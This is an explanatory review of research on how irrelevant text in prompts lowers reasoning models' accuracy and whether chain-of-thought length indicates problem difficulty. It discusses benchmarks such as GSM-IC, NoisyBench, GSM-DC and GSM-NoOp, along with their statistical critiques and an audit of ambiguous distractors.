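# Irrelevant context in reasoning models, and chain-of-thought length as a signal of problem difficulty

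## What are reasoning models, irrelevant context and chain-of-thought length?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought, the intermediate text between the question and the final answer. In it the model typically restates the problem, works towards a solution, checks the result and often starts over. OpenAI's o1 (2024) first showed how much this could improve results in mathematics and programming, but OpenAI kept o1's chains hidden. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with open weights and readable chains, so a good deal of the research on how these models reason uses it.

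Text in the prompt that is irrelevant to the question can lower a reasoning model's accuracy. It can also lengthen or shorten what the model writes before it answers.

### How a chain of thought comes about

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

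Each new token is added to the model's input, so what the model has already written affects what it writes next. This is why a chain of thought can help. Once the model has written "4 × 12 = 48", it can use the 48 in the next step instead of computing both steps at once. Wrong lines and irrelevant digressions also stay in the input. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt gives a different chain of a different length each time, and researchers tend to sample several.

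Developers get long chains mostly through reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. If attempts that include checking and backtracking end in correct answers more often, these steps become more common and the chains grow. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, this way, with rewards only for accuracy and format. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), the model's average response lengthened as its scores rose.

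Some of that growth may have little to do with better reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces part of it to the formula of GRPO, the training algorithm that DeepSeek used. GRPO samples a group of responses to one question and gives a response with reward r the advantage A = (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then divides A evenly among the response's tokens. If two of four responses are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. A wrong response of 100 tokens then takes a penalty of 0.01 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens takes a penalty of 0.001 per token. Training therefore discourages long wrong responses less than short ones, and it favours short correct responses over long ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports the same bias and attributes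 the longer outputs to wrong responses that had grown disproportionately long.

Training can also shorten chains of thought. In the audio-reasoning experiments of *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO drove the average response length towards zero because the model could earn the reward without intermediate reasoning. Chain length therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the problem, which is a reason for caution in using token count to judge difficulty.

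### Irrelevant context and its kinds

Irrelevant context is any text in the prompt that does not change the correct answer. A single piece of it is called a distractor, whether it was included by accident or added by an experimenter. Accidental distractors are common, such as when a search tool returns a document on a related subject, a conversation has moved through several topics, or a user pastes in a whole email when two lines would be enough. Text can be on the same topic as the question and still be irrelevant. For example, the price of some pencils is irrelevant to a question about how many pencils there are.

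*Mara buys 4 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 12 pencils. She gives 9 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left?* The answer to this example problem is 4 × 12 − 9 = 39, and it is the same in every row below.

| Version | What the prompt contains besides the problem |
|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing |
| Unrelated document | A page on the history of a lighthouse, placed before the problem |
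| Old chat turns | An earlier exchange in which the user asked how long to boil an egg |
| Extra clause | "Each box costs 3 euros," inserted after the second sentence |
| Hard negative | A note that Mara's cousin Lena bought 6 boxes of pencils, 10 in each, and gave 14 to a friend |

A hard negative is a distractor written to resemble the question closely without helping to answer it. Lena's pencils are an example, because they share nearly everything with the problem, while the lighthouse shares nothing with it. A model that answers 46 has solved the wrong problem. The extra clause falls between these two: it is short and on topic, and it appears inside the problem itself, where school exercises normally include only what the solver needs.

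*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduced NoisyBench, a benchmark that covers three of these kinds of distractor. The researchers ran eleven existing datasets, covering question answering over retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use, first without a distractor and then with one. The unrelated documents came from an existing question-answering collection, and the old chats came from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. A language model wrote the hard negatives to match each benchmark question. The researchers then filtered out distractors that might help with the answer, which removed 2.7% of the data and left 2,766 examples per setting.

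A filter of this kind is necessary because a distractor that leaks a hint would hide the harm done by irrelevant context. A distractor that changes the correct answer would not be irrelevant, so a model that used it would not be making a mistake. Hard negatives carry most of this risk because they are written to be as close to the question as possible.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, put their distractors inside the problem. Each prompt starts with something like an apple and an orange, continues with one to five snippets of irrelevant mathematics or Python code, and ends with the question of how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. In either design, the distractor enters the model as ordinary, unlabelled tokens in the same sequence as the question, and the model must separate the two using attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier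 tokens at each step.

### How people measure and set the length

The length of a chain is the number of tokens in it, called reasoning tokens. With an open model such as DeepSeek-R1, a researcher can count and read them. The large commercial providers hide the raw chain and show a summary at most, so outsiders have to rely on the billed token count. OpenAI charges reasoning tokens as output tokens and reports their number with each response. It says that a request may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands. An example in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, an earlier edition of the same guide, shows 1,024 reasoning tokens out of 1,186 output tokens. The example in Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* shows 312 out of 348, and Anthropic warns that the billed count will not match the visible text. Google also charges for the full chain and returns only the summary.

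A billed token count doesn't show what the tokens contain, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 300 of them were about the price of the pencils. Counts from different models also aren't directly comparable. Anthropic notes that the tokenizer it introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 produces roughly 30% more tokens than its older one for the same text, so the count could rise by that much between two models even if the chains were identical. In its "pro" mode, OpenAI bills all the model work behind an answer as one total, which may not match the length of any single chain.

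Users mostly set chain-of-thought length through an effort level, which is a menu next to the send button in the Claude app and a parameter for programmers. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", but many models accept only part of it, and GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept "none". Anthropic has five levels, from "low" to "max", and users cannot turn off thinking on Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". It also warns that the same level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The only firm limit is a cap on total output, which cuts off the response when it is reached.

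Token budgets are more specific, but models don't always keep to them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts a budget of 128 to 32,768 tokens, but Google says the model may overshoot or undershoot it. For Gemini 3 models, the company now recommends levels instead. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 does not keep to a budget written into the prompt.

Experimenters therefore try to influence the length and then measure the result. Gema and colleagues studied length in two ways. In their controlled setup, they asked for a token budget, such as 0, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096. They found only a modest correlation between the requested and actual lengths, so they plotted accuracy against the average length the models produced. In their natural setup, they mentioned no budget, sampled five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest and compared accuracy across the ranks.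 Because the experimenters changed the budget in the controlled setup, a fall in accuracy there may be an effect of longer thinking. This is harder to infer from the natural setup, where they only observed the length, because whatever made the model write more on one attempt may also have made it fail.

By default, the models are supposed to find the right length themselves. OpenAI says that its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks and more on complex ones, and Google says much the same of Gemini. These are product descriptions that give no measurements and don't define "simple".

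### What "difficult" can mean

Intrinsic difficulty does not depend on who is solving the problem. One definition is the number of steps that a known algorithm needs, which is two for Mara's pencils (a multiplication and a subtraction). Model-relative difficulty is how often a given model fails the problem over repeated attempts, so it varies between models. Human-judged difficulty is based on people's ratings or on the share of people who get the problem wrong.

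Models and people agree only weakly on which problems are hard. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared what people found hard with what models missed in the New York Times Spelling Bee, a puzzle in which players form words from seven letters, using data from 10,000 human solvers per puzzle. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.28 to 0.30 for four Qwen models of different sizes and 0.42 for the best model, a Claude Haiku. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that exam questions that are hard for people are frequently trivial for models, and that larger models are not reliably closer to human judgement.

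In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes (simple predictors that read a model's internal activations) on 60 models. On competition mathematics, the probes recovered human difficulty labels with a correlation of about 0.88, but they were much worse at recovering difficulty measured by models' own performance. So a model's activations can encode fairly well how hard people find a problem, even though the model's own failures follow a different ranking of difficulty.

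The fruit-counting problem of Gema and colleagues shows that intrinsic difficulty, difficulty for a person and difficulty for a model can differ. The problem only requires counting to two, and a person would presumably find it trivial after some puzzlement about the irrelevant mathematics. Yet with five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek-R1 in the natural setup answered correctly about 70% of the time in its shortest responses and about 30% in its longest. Judged by how often the model fails, the problem is hard for it. Gema and colleagues remark that adding distractors does not make the core question harder, although accuracy falls and the chains of thought lengthen.

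That remark connects two questions: how much irrelevant context harms a reasoning model's answers, and whether chain-of-thought length reliably indicates a problem's difficulty. A distractor changes the prompt without changing the problem. If the prompt mentions Lena's pencils as well as Mara's, the answer is still 39, reached by the same two operations. If the chain of thought then doubles in length, intrinsic difficulty cannot be the reason. Length might still track model-relative difficulty, provided the model also fails more often. But if the model still answers 39 as reliably as before, length is tracking neither kind of difficulty, and the model probably used the extra tokens on Lena's pencils.

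## How much does irrelevant context lower accuracy?

Researchers had measured this drop in accuracy before reasoning models existed. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school arithmetic problems that the models of the time could mostly solve and made many variants of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. For example, they added a sentence about the age of Claire's father to a problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire. The resulting test, GSM-IC, has 58,052 problems.

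With a prompt containing one worked solution, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 problems with an added sentence. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the topic of the problem (63.1%) than when it was on another topic (80.7%). It was also lower when the sentence was about a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem than when it was about a stranger. A later test, GSM-NoOp, drew attention to the separate question of whether a model is wrong to use such a sentence.

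Shi and colleagues also report a much lower figure for the same answers, 6.0%. This is the share of the 100 original problems for which the model solved every variant in the sample. Each problem has about 40 variants, and one miss is enough to fail it. A model with an independent 72.4% chance of solving each variant would almost never solve all 40. The 6.0% shows that very few problems were safe from every distractor, but the 72.4% is a better measure of how often a distractor does harm.

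### Reasoning models and longer distractors

GSM-IC tested models that wrote a few lines before answering, and its distractors were one sentence long. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues published NoisyBench, which tested seven reasoning models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-R1-0528, gpt-oss-120b, two Qwen3 models, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Most of its distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens.

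Three of the eleven datasets test question answering from retrieved documents (SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique). Three test reasoning, through competition mathematics (AIME 2025), logic puzzles (BBEH-Mini) and science questions (GPQA-Diamond). Three test alignment, covering survival instinct, self-awareness and social bias (BBQ). The last two, from TauBench, test the use of tools to handle requests from airline and shop customers. Each model answered the same questions under four conditions: no distractor, unrelated documents, old chats and hard negatives. The retrieval datasets came with their own hard negatives, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those for the other datasets.

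The scores are mostly not plain accuracy. For nine of the datasets, Lee and colleagues used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a question and c of them are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong. Where the original benchmark did not specify k, the researchers set it to 8, so a miss there means that the model failed eight times. On TauBench they used the opposite rule, under which all k attempts have to succeed. A weak model can easily end up near zero on a test like that.

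Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 without distractors to 48.0 with hard negatives. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 49.4 with old chats, 45.5 with unrelated documents and slightly less with hard negatives (41.6).

Length alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. When Lee and colleagues mixed several kinds of distractor and shortened each one to keep the total length constant, the mixtures lowered accuracy more than any single kind. Accuracy also fell as the distractor became more similar to the question. Larger models were more robust, but most of the gain in the Qwen3 family came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the models with 14 and 32 billion were nearly identical. Old chats lowered accuracy most when they came after the question, because the model then tended to answer the last message instead.

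Lee and colleagues found that agentic workflows, in which a model calls tools and decides on its next step from what they return, often made the errors worse because the model relied too heavily on noisy tool output. A distractor can do more damage in an agent than in a single question, because a misread search result can determine the next search, and the results of that search then enter the context too.

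### Where the figure of 80% comes from

NoisyBench is best known for the claim that distractors lower performance by "up to 80%". That number depends heavily on how Lee and colleagues combined the eleven scores. They used the harmonic mean,

H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ),

where the x's are the scores and n is 11. A small score has a large reciprocal, so one score near zero can dominate the whole sum.

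Suppose a model scores 50 on all eleven tests, and a distractor lowers only one of these scores, to 1. The arithmetic mean falls from 50 to 45.5, while the harmonic mean falls 82%, to 11 / (10/50 + 1/1) = 9.2.

The pattern is similar for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model behind the headline figure. Its harmonic mean fell 80.6%, from 32.4 without distractors to 6.3 with hard negatives. These means imply that the reciprocals of its 11 scores sum to 11/32.4 = 0.34 without distractors and 11/6.3 = 1.75 with hard negatives. A single score of 0.7, whose reciprocal is 1.43, would be enough to explain the entire increase. The arithmetic mean of the same scores fell from about 48.5 to 26.8.

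| Model | Average | No distractor | Hard negatives | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Harmonic | 77.8 | 48.0 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Harmonic | 32.4 | 6.3 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Arithmetic | 48.5 | 26.8 | 45% |

The 80% fall is in the harmonic mean, which is useful because it prevents a model from making up for total failure on one task with good results on the others. But most readers will take "80%" to mean that the model lost four out of five correct answers. On the ordinary average it lost a little under half, which is still a very large fall. Both figures are for the worst-affected model, which has 8 billion parameters, under the worst kind of distractor. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro are also harmonic means, so its weakest tests count most.

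The choice of average also affects how much the kind of distractor seems to matter. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the arithmetic means are 52.6 with unrelated documents, 53.7 with old chats and 50.3 with hard negatives. The largest gap between them is 3.4 points, compared with 7.8 for the harmonic means.

The paper's text also says that random distractors lowered scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94.0 to 60.5 in one case and from 93.0 to 33.7 in another. In the paper's own results, both lower figures are in the rows for hard negatives. This matters because unrelated documents and old chats often get into prompts by accident, whereas a language model wrote these hard negatives specifically to confuse. The figures show that text resembling the question can badly disrupt a model's answers about social groups, but they are not evidence that a random web page would do the same.

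Lee and colleagues retitled a later version for the ICLR 2026 conference. Its abstract repeats the "up to 80%" figure and does not discuss BBQ.

### Controlling the number of distractors

A NoisyBench distractor is a long text, so it is hard to say how much distraction it contains. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) specified that amount exactly by generating problems from graphs. Each node is a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second quantity depends on the first. In the pencil problem, arrows run from the number of boxes and the number of pencils per box to the total, and from the total and the number given away to the number left. Following the arrows in order gives the one correct path to the answer.

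To build the benchmark, called GSM-DC, the program then adds distractor nodes off this path. A distractor may depend on a quantity in the solution, but not the reverse. "Lena has 5 more pencils than Mara had at the start" would be allowed, because Lena's number doesn't affect Mara's answer. Finally, the program uses templates to turn every node and arrow into a sentence, and shuffles the relevant and irrelevant sentences together. All arithmetic is modulo 5 (only the remainder after division by 5 counts), so that large numbers don't cause errors of their own.

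Since the program knows the correct path, it can check a model's written steps automatically. Yang and colleagues use three scores:

- Path accuracy requires that the model uses every quantity it needs and brings in no extraneous one, whether or not the arithmetic is right.
- Step accuracy requires a correct path and also correct arithmetic in every step.
- Answer accuracy requires only the correct final answer.

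A model that adds Lena's pencils to Mara's is using the wrong method, while one that writes 4 × 12 = 46 is using the right method but has made an arithmetic mistake.

Yang and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 15 distractors on problems that needed two to five steps, using 100 problems for each combination. Step accuracy, the share of derivations with no errors, fell in all six models as distractors were added. On five-step problems, it fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen for Grok-3-Beta, and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. Final-answer accuracy fell considerably less. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the strict answer format, which the models had learnt from examples in the prompt. Lucky guesses may also contribute, because arithmetic modulo 5 has only five possible answers.

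The paper also claims that distractors do more harm in longer problems. It describes the error rate E as a power of the number of distractors m,

E ∝ m^δ,

and gives Grok-3-Beta an exponent δ of about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step ones. Going from one distractor to fifteen would then multiply the error rate by 15^0.11 ≈ 1.3 in the short problems and by 15^0.49 ≈ 3.8 in the long ones.

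The second of these cannot describe the step accuracy quoted above, because Grok's error rate on five-step problems was already 57% with one distractor, and 3.8 times that is more than 100%. The actual rise, from 57% to 81%, corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13. The fit may have used one of the other two scores. There is solid evidence that errors increase with the number of distractors, but it is unclear how much faster they increase in longer problems.

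The best numbers for separating wrong paths from wrong arithmetic come from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model that Yang and colleagues trained on problems of this type without distractors. On new problems of up to 15 steps, its step accuracy was 82.0% without distractors and 35.9% with them. Distractors lowered accuracy mostly by leading the model to calculate the wrong things. With distractors, it took a wrong path in 58.7% of the problems (a path accuracy of 41.3%), and in another 5.4% it found the right path but made an arithmetic mistake. Yang and colleagues stress that distractors disturb the arithmetic too, but the 5.4% includes any arithmetic mistakes the model would have made without them.

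GPT-4.1 and the Llama models in this study are not reasoning models, so GSM-DC is better evidence of how distractors cause errors than of how badly they affect a model that checks its work at length.

### Newer models

In several 2026 tests of more recent models, the share of correct answers lost to irrelevant context ranged from almost none to about a third.

*QMFOL* (2026) resembles GSM-DC in design but uses logic problems instead of arithmetic. It adds as many as 20 irrelevant rules to problems about which things have which properties, with 576 problems at each level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 85.9% correct without distractors to 76.6% with 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 at high effort and DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode lost less, while Qwen3-32B lost 26.4 percentage points, the most of any model. To control for length, the experiment also included equally long prompts without the distracting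 rules. Qwen3-32B scored 75.7% on these, almost the same as its 76.7% on the original problems, so the content of the added text caused nearly all of this model's loss in accuracy.

Even many irrelevant rules may not lower accuracy if the problem is easy enough. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested models on problems with a fixed chain of four deductions. Qwen3.5-9B, gpt-oss-20b and several others still answered every problem correctly with 128 irrelevant rules in the prompt, but the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 dropped to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules. Some models without reasoning training did better than this DeepSeek-R1 model, so long reasoning does not guarantee that irrelevant context won't lower accuracy.

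In the broadest comparison of this kind, Akimitsu (2026), *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate microeconomics problems, with and without a passage that looks relevant but isn't needed. The passage was typically 37 words long, but it lowered the probability of a correct answer by 12.3 percentage points, about a quarter of the models' average accuracy. All but one of the models did worse with it.

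| Kind of model | Number | Without the passage | With the passage | Fall in points | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection, because the difference between the groups' percentage-point drops could be due to chance. In the last column, calculated from the same figures, the reasoning models appear somewhat better because they had more correct answers to lose. Neither measure settles whether reasoning helps, since the bottom row has only five models and the groups differ in much more than whether they reason. The data do show that a reasoning model can lose more than a tenth of its accuracy when two sentences of plausible text are added.

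The wrong answers were also hard to spot. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the final answer followed from the stated reasoning about as often with the irrelevant passage (84.6%) as without it (85.9%), so a typical wrong answer still came with coherent reasoning. Another language model, Grok 4.3, graded the answers, and a second model agreed with it on 97.6% of the answers it checked. The problems are private to keep them out of training data, so readers can't easily judge how misleading the passages are.

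Text that resembles nothing in the question has a much smaller effect on average accuracy. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, but almost nothing on the other three. One small Gemini model gained 8.5 points on science questions.

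Gibberish lowers accuracy on some questions and raises it on others, and these changes offset each other in the averages. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the change for each question separately, with 20 attempts in each condition, and subtracted an estimate of the change that chance alone would produce. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 2.1 points overall but by 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by 10.0 points on its worst-affected tenth, although its overall accuracy rose slightly. The worst-affected questions were different for every model, with an average correlation of 0.00 between models on this benchmark, so a reader could not have identified them from the questions alone.

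A change this rare hardly matters to someone asking a single question, but it matters more for agents. If an agent has a 2% chance of going wrong at each of 50 independent steps, it has a 64% chance of going wrong at least once. However, Zhang and colleagues tested only single questions, mostly with reasoning switched off. Even a low level of reasoning made GPT-5.4 considerably more stable.

This result contrasts with Akimitsu's. A passage of about 37 words that fits the problem lowered accuracy more on average than 10,000 tokens of nonsense did for any of these models. The two studies used different questions and mostly different settings, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with the length control in *QMFOL* and with the much older finding from GSM-IC that on-topic sentences do more harm. A distractor's similarity to the problem seems to matter more than its length.

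But unrelated text sometimes lowers accuracy. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash Preview's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 67.0% in one condition with irrelevant context, but was 80.3% and 82.5% in two others. How the extra text enters the prompt can evidently make a large difference, even for the same model.

The newest models in any of these tests are GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, which *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested on questions about real-world graphs hidden in very long prompts. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% with 200,000 tokens of context to 60% with 922,000, while GPT-5.6-Luna's stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant, and the type of filler (essays, code or Wikipedia articles) made no clear difference. *GraphNIAH* compared only different amounts and kinds of filler, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the models lose relative to a clean prompt.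 None of the tests includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and the largest drops in accuracy, on NoisyBench, all come from models released in 2025.

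## Is the model wrong to use the extra information?

A test of irrelevant context marks an answer as wrong if the model has used text it was supposed to ignore. This is fair only if the text has no bearing on the answer. Critics object that many of the added clauses are ambiguous and that a reasonable person might use them too. If so, part of the measured loss in accuracy comes from badly written questions.

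If the sentence "Mara's brother is 7 years old" were added to Mara's problem, it would be plainly irrelevant, because his age doesn't affect how many pencils she has left. "Five of the pencils she has left are broken" would be less clearly irrelevant. Broken pencils are still pencils, so the literal answer is still 39. But someone who assumes the question is about usable pencils would answer 34, which is sensible but wrong under an answer key that accepts only 39.

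### Why readers expect every sentence to matter

The philosopher Paul Grice (1975) argued that people interpret each other by assuming that both sides are cooperating. His maxim of relation is to be relevant. When a remark seems to break this maxim, listeners usually look for a reading that makes it relevant. If someone asks whether there is any coffee and hears "the shop closes at six", they understand that there is none and that they should hurry.

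Readers may also infer that a writer had a reason for including information that seems unnecessary, for example that it will matter later in the story (Fukumura and Van Gompel, 2017, *How do violations of Gricean maxims affect reading*). A reader of the pencil problem can likewise infer that the author presumably had a reason to mention the broken pencils. Mentioning them changes the answer only if they don't count as pencils, so the author probably wants 34.

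This reasoning doesn't justify every use of an added sentence. A reader may also wonder why the problem gives the brother's age, but the age doesn't affect the number of pencils on any sensible reading. A model that subtracts 7 has made a mistake, whatever it assumed about the author's intentions.

Mathematics problems give readers and models more reason to expect that every number matters. *DAGGER* (2026), a study of distractors in Bangla word problems, used GPT-4.1 to check its training problems for existing distractors and found an average of 0.21 per problem. A model that has learnt from such problems will usually be right to use all the numbers.

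### GSM-NoOp

Much of the argument about ambiguity concerns a test from 2024. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models. For a variant called GSM-NoOp, they also added statements that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. (In programming, a "no-op" is an instruction that does nothing.)

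In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both Llama3-8B and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Accuracy fell sharply in every model. The table shows five of them, including the two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview.

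| Model | New names and numbers only | With an added statement | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 79.1% | 22.3% | 56.8 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of "up to 65%", appears to be the number of percentage points Phi-3-mini fell from its score of 83.7% on the full GSM8K test.

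Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. They suggested that the models had seen many problems in which a similar phrase called for subtraction, and so subtracted here too. They also observed that models often turned the word "discount" into multiplication regardless of context. They thought this was probably because the training problems contained only necessary information. The ambiguity objection is based on nearly the same fact, but under it the resulting habit is a reasonable expectation about how people write problems.

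Some of the published examples are less ambiguous than others. Leaving small kiwis out of a count of kiwis is hard to defend. Another problem gives current prices for school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The o1-preview model took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291, which is also hard to defend.

A third problem is to find how much more 10 loaves of bread at $9 each cost than 10 muffins at $3 each, if the buyers plan to donate 3 loaves and 2 muffins. The intended answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. Many people would probably hesitate over this problem, because the donation is a condition in the question itself and would be pointless there if it didn't change the answer.

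One of the paper's experiments counts against the ambiguity objection. The researchers put eight GSM-NoOp problems in the prompt, each with a solution that didn't use the added statement. These examples should have shown a careful reader that such statements were meant to be ignored, even if they were ambiguous at first. But Llama-3-8B did no better with the examples, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Both are small models, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4o or o1-preview would have improved.

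### The statistical criticism

The conclusion about pattern matching also rested on a finding unrelated to irrelevant context. Most models scored lower on the new versions of the problems than on the 100 originals, even though only names and numbers had changed. Two later analyses found this evidence weak.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, pointed out that a score based on 100 questions is imprecise. If a model answers each of N questions correctly with probability p, the number of correct answers has variance Np(1 − p). For 100 questions and p = 0.8, the standard deviation is 4, so chance can easily move the score by up to 8 points either way. In their analysis, 21 of the 25 models showed no statistically significant difference between the original and new problems. Three did significantly worse on the new ones and one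 did significantly better.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again. Fifty versions of one problem are not fifty independent questions, so their statistical model allows each template its own difficulty. In its fuller form it is

log[P / (1 − P)] = b₀ + b₁V + b₂γ + u,

where P is the probability of a correct answer, V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and u is the template's own difficulty. The term γ measures how large the numbers in the question are, by adding up their base-10 logarithms. For Mara's problem, with the numbers 4, 12 and 9, it is about 2.6 before centring on the average. If changing the names and numbers makes a problem harder for a model, b₁ should be negative.

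Without the γ term, only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, a difference Mirzadeh and colleagues had played down. Including γ to account for this difference removed the significance in four of the eight models, so larger numbers may explain at least part of the effect in those four. The reanalysis covers only models from the original study with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about current models.

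Mirzadeh and colleagues replied to the earlier criticism in a later version of their paper. They argue that a true reasoner who can solve a problem should also solve it when only the names have changed, so they reject treating each answer as a weighted coin toss. They accept that their results are not statistically significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues.

Neither reanalysis undermines the GSM-NoOp results. Długosz and colleagues left the added statements out of their study, and Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse with them. GPT-4o's score fell by 32 points, which is far too much to be due to chance. But it is still unclear whether the added statements were really irrelevant.

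### An audit of the added clauses

A replication in March 2026 addressed this question directly. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the replicators made their own. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write one irrelevant but plausible numerical statement for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, using the paper's published examples as a guide. This gave 945 usable problems.

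Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, then judged whether each statement was truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. The main analysis kept only the 117 statements (12.4%) that GPT-5.5 judged truly irrelevant. One of these, in a problem about a smaller purchase, mentioned a discount for buying at least 50 items. One rejected statement said that three of a basketball player's baskets were worth two points instead of three. That could well change his total, so a model probably wouldn't be wrong to use it.

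The replicators tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. With all 945 statements, accuracy fell almost as much as in the original paper. With the 117 audited statements, it fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. On this evidence, the large drop came almost entirely from statements that a reader could reasonably have used.

The replication is good evidence that ambiguity can inflate results like those of GSM-NoOp, but it can't show how many of the original statements were ambiguous. The new statements may differ from Apple's, even though they lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

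The audit is also open to doubt. The two auditors agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Claude Opus 4.6 would have kept 36% of the statements, about three times as many as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's standard isn't always clear. For example, it rejected a statement about last month's price but accepted one about days off in an earlier month. Still, the falls were indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection, so the main result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's stricter standard.

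A more serious problem is that both auditors are language models. Whatever leads a model to use a statement in its calculation might also lead an auditor to call the statement ambiguous. The audit would then remove the statements that mislead language models, including some that would mislead few people, and the drop in accuracy would disappear because of how the sample was chosen. The replicators also read the questions generously. They defend leaving unusually small apricots out of a count because the questioner must have had a reason to mention them, but the same reasoning would make 185 kiwis a reasonable answer.

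The remaining sample is also small, at 117 questions. Chance alone can move a score of 95% by about 4 points either way, so the test could miss a real fall of a few points, though not one of 30. All the problems are at grade-school level, so the test doesn't show how the same models handle irrelevant statements in problems that are hard for them.

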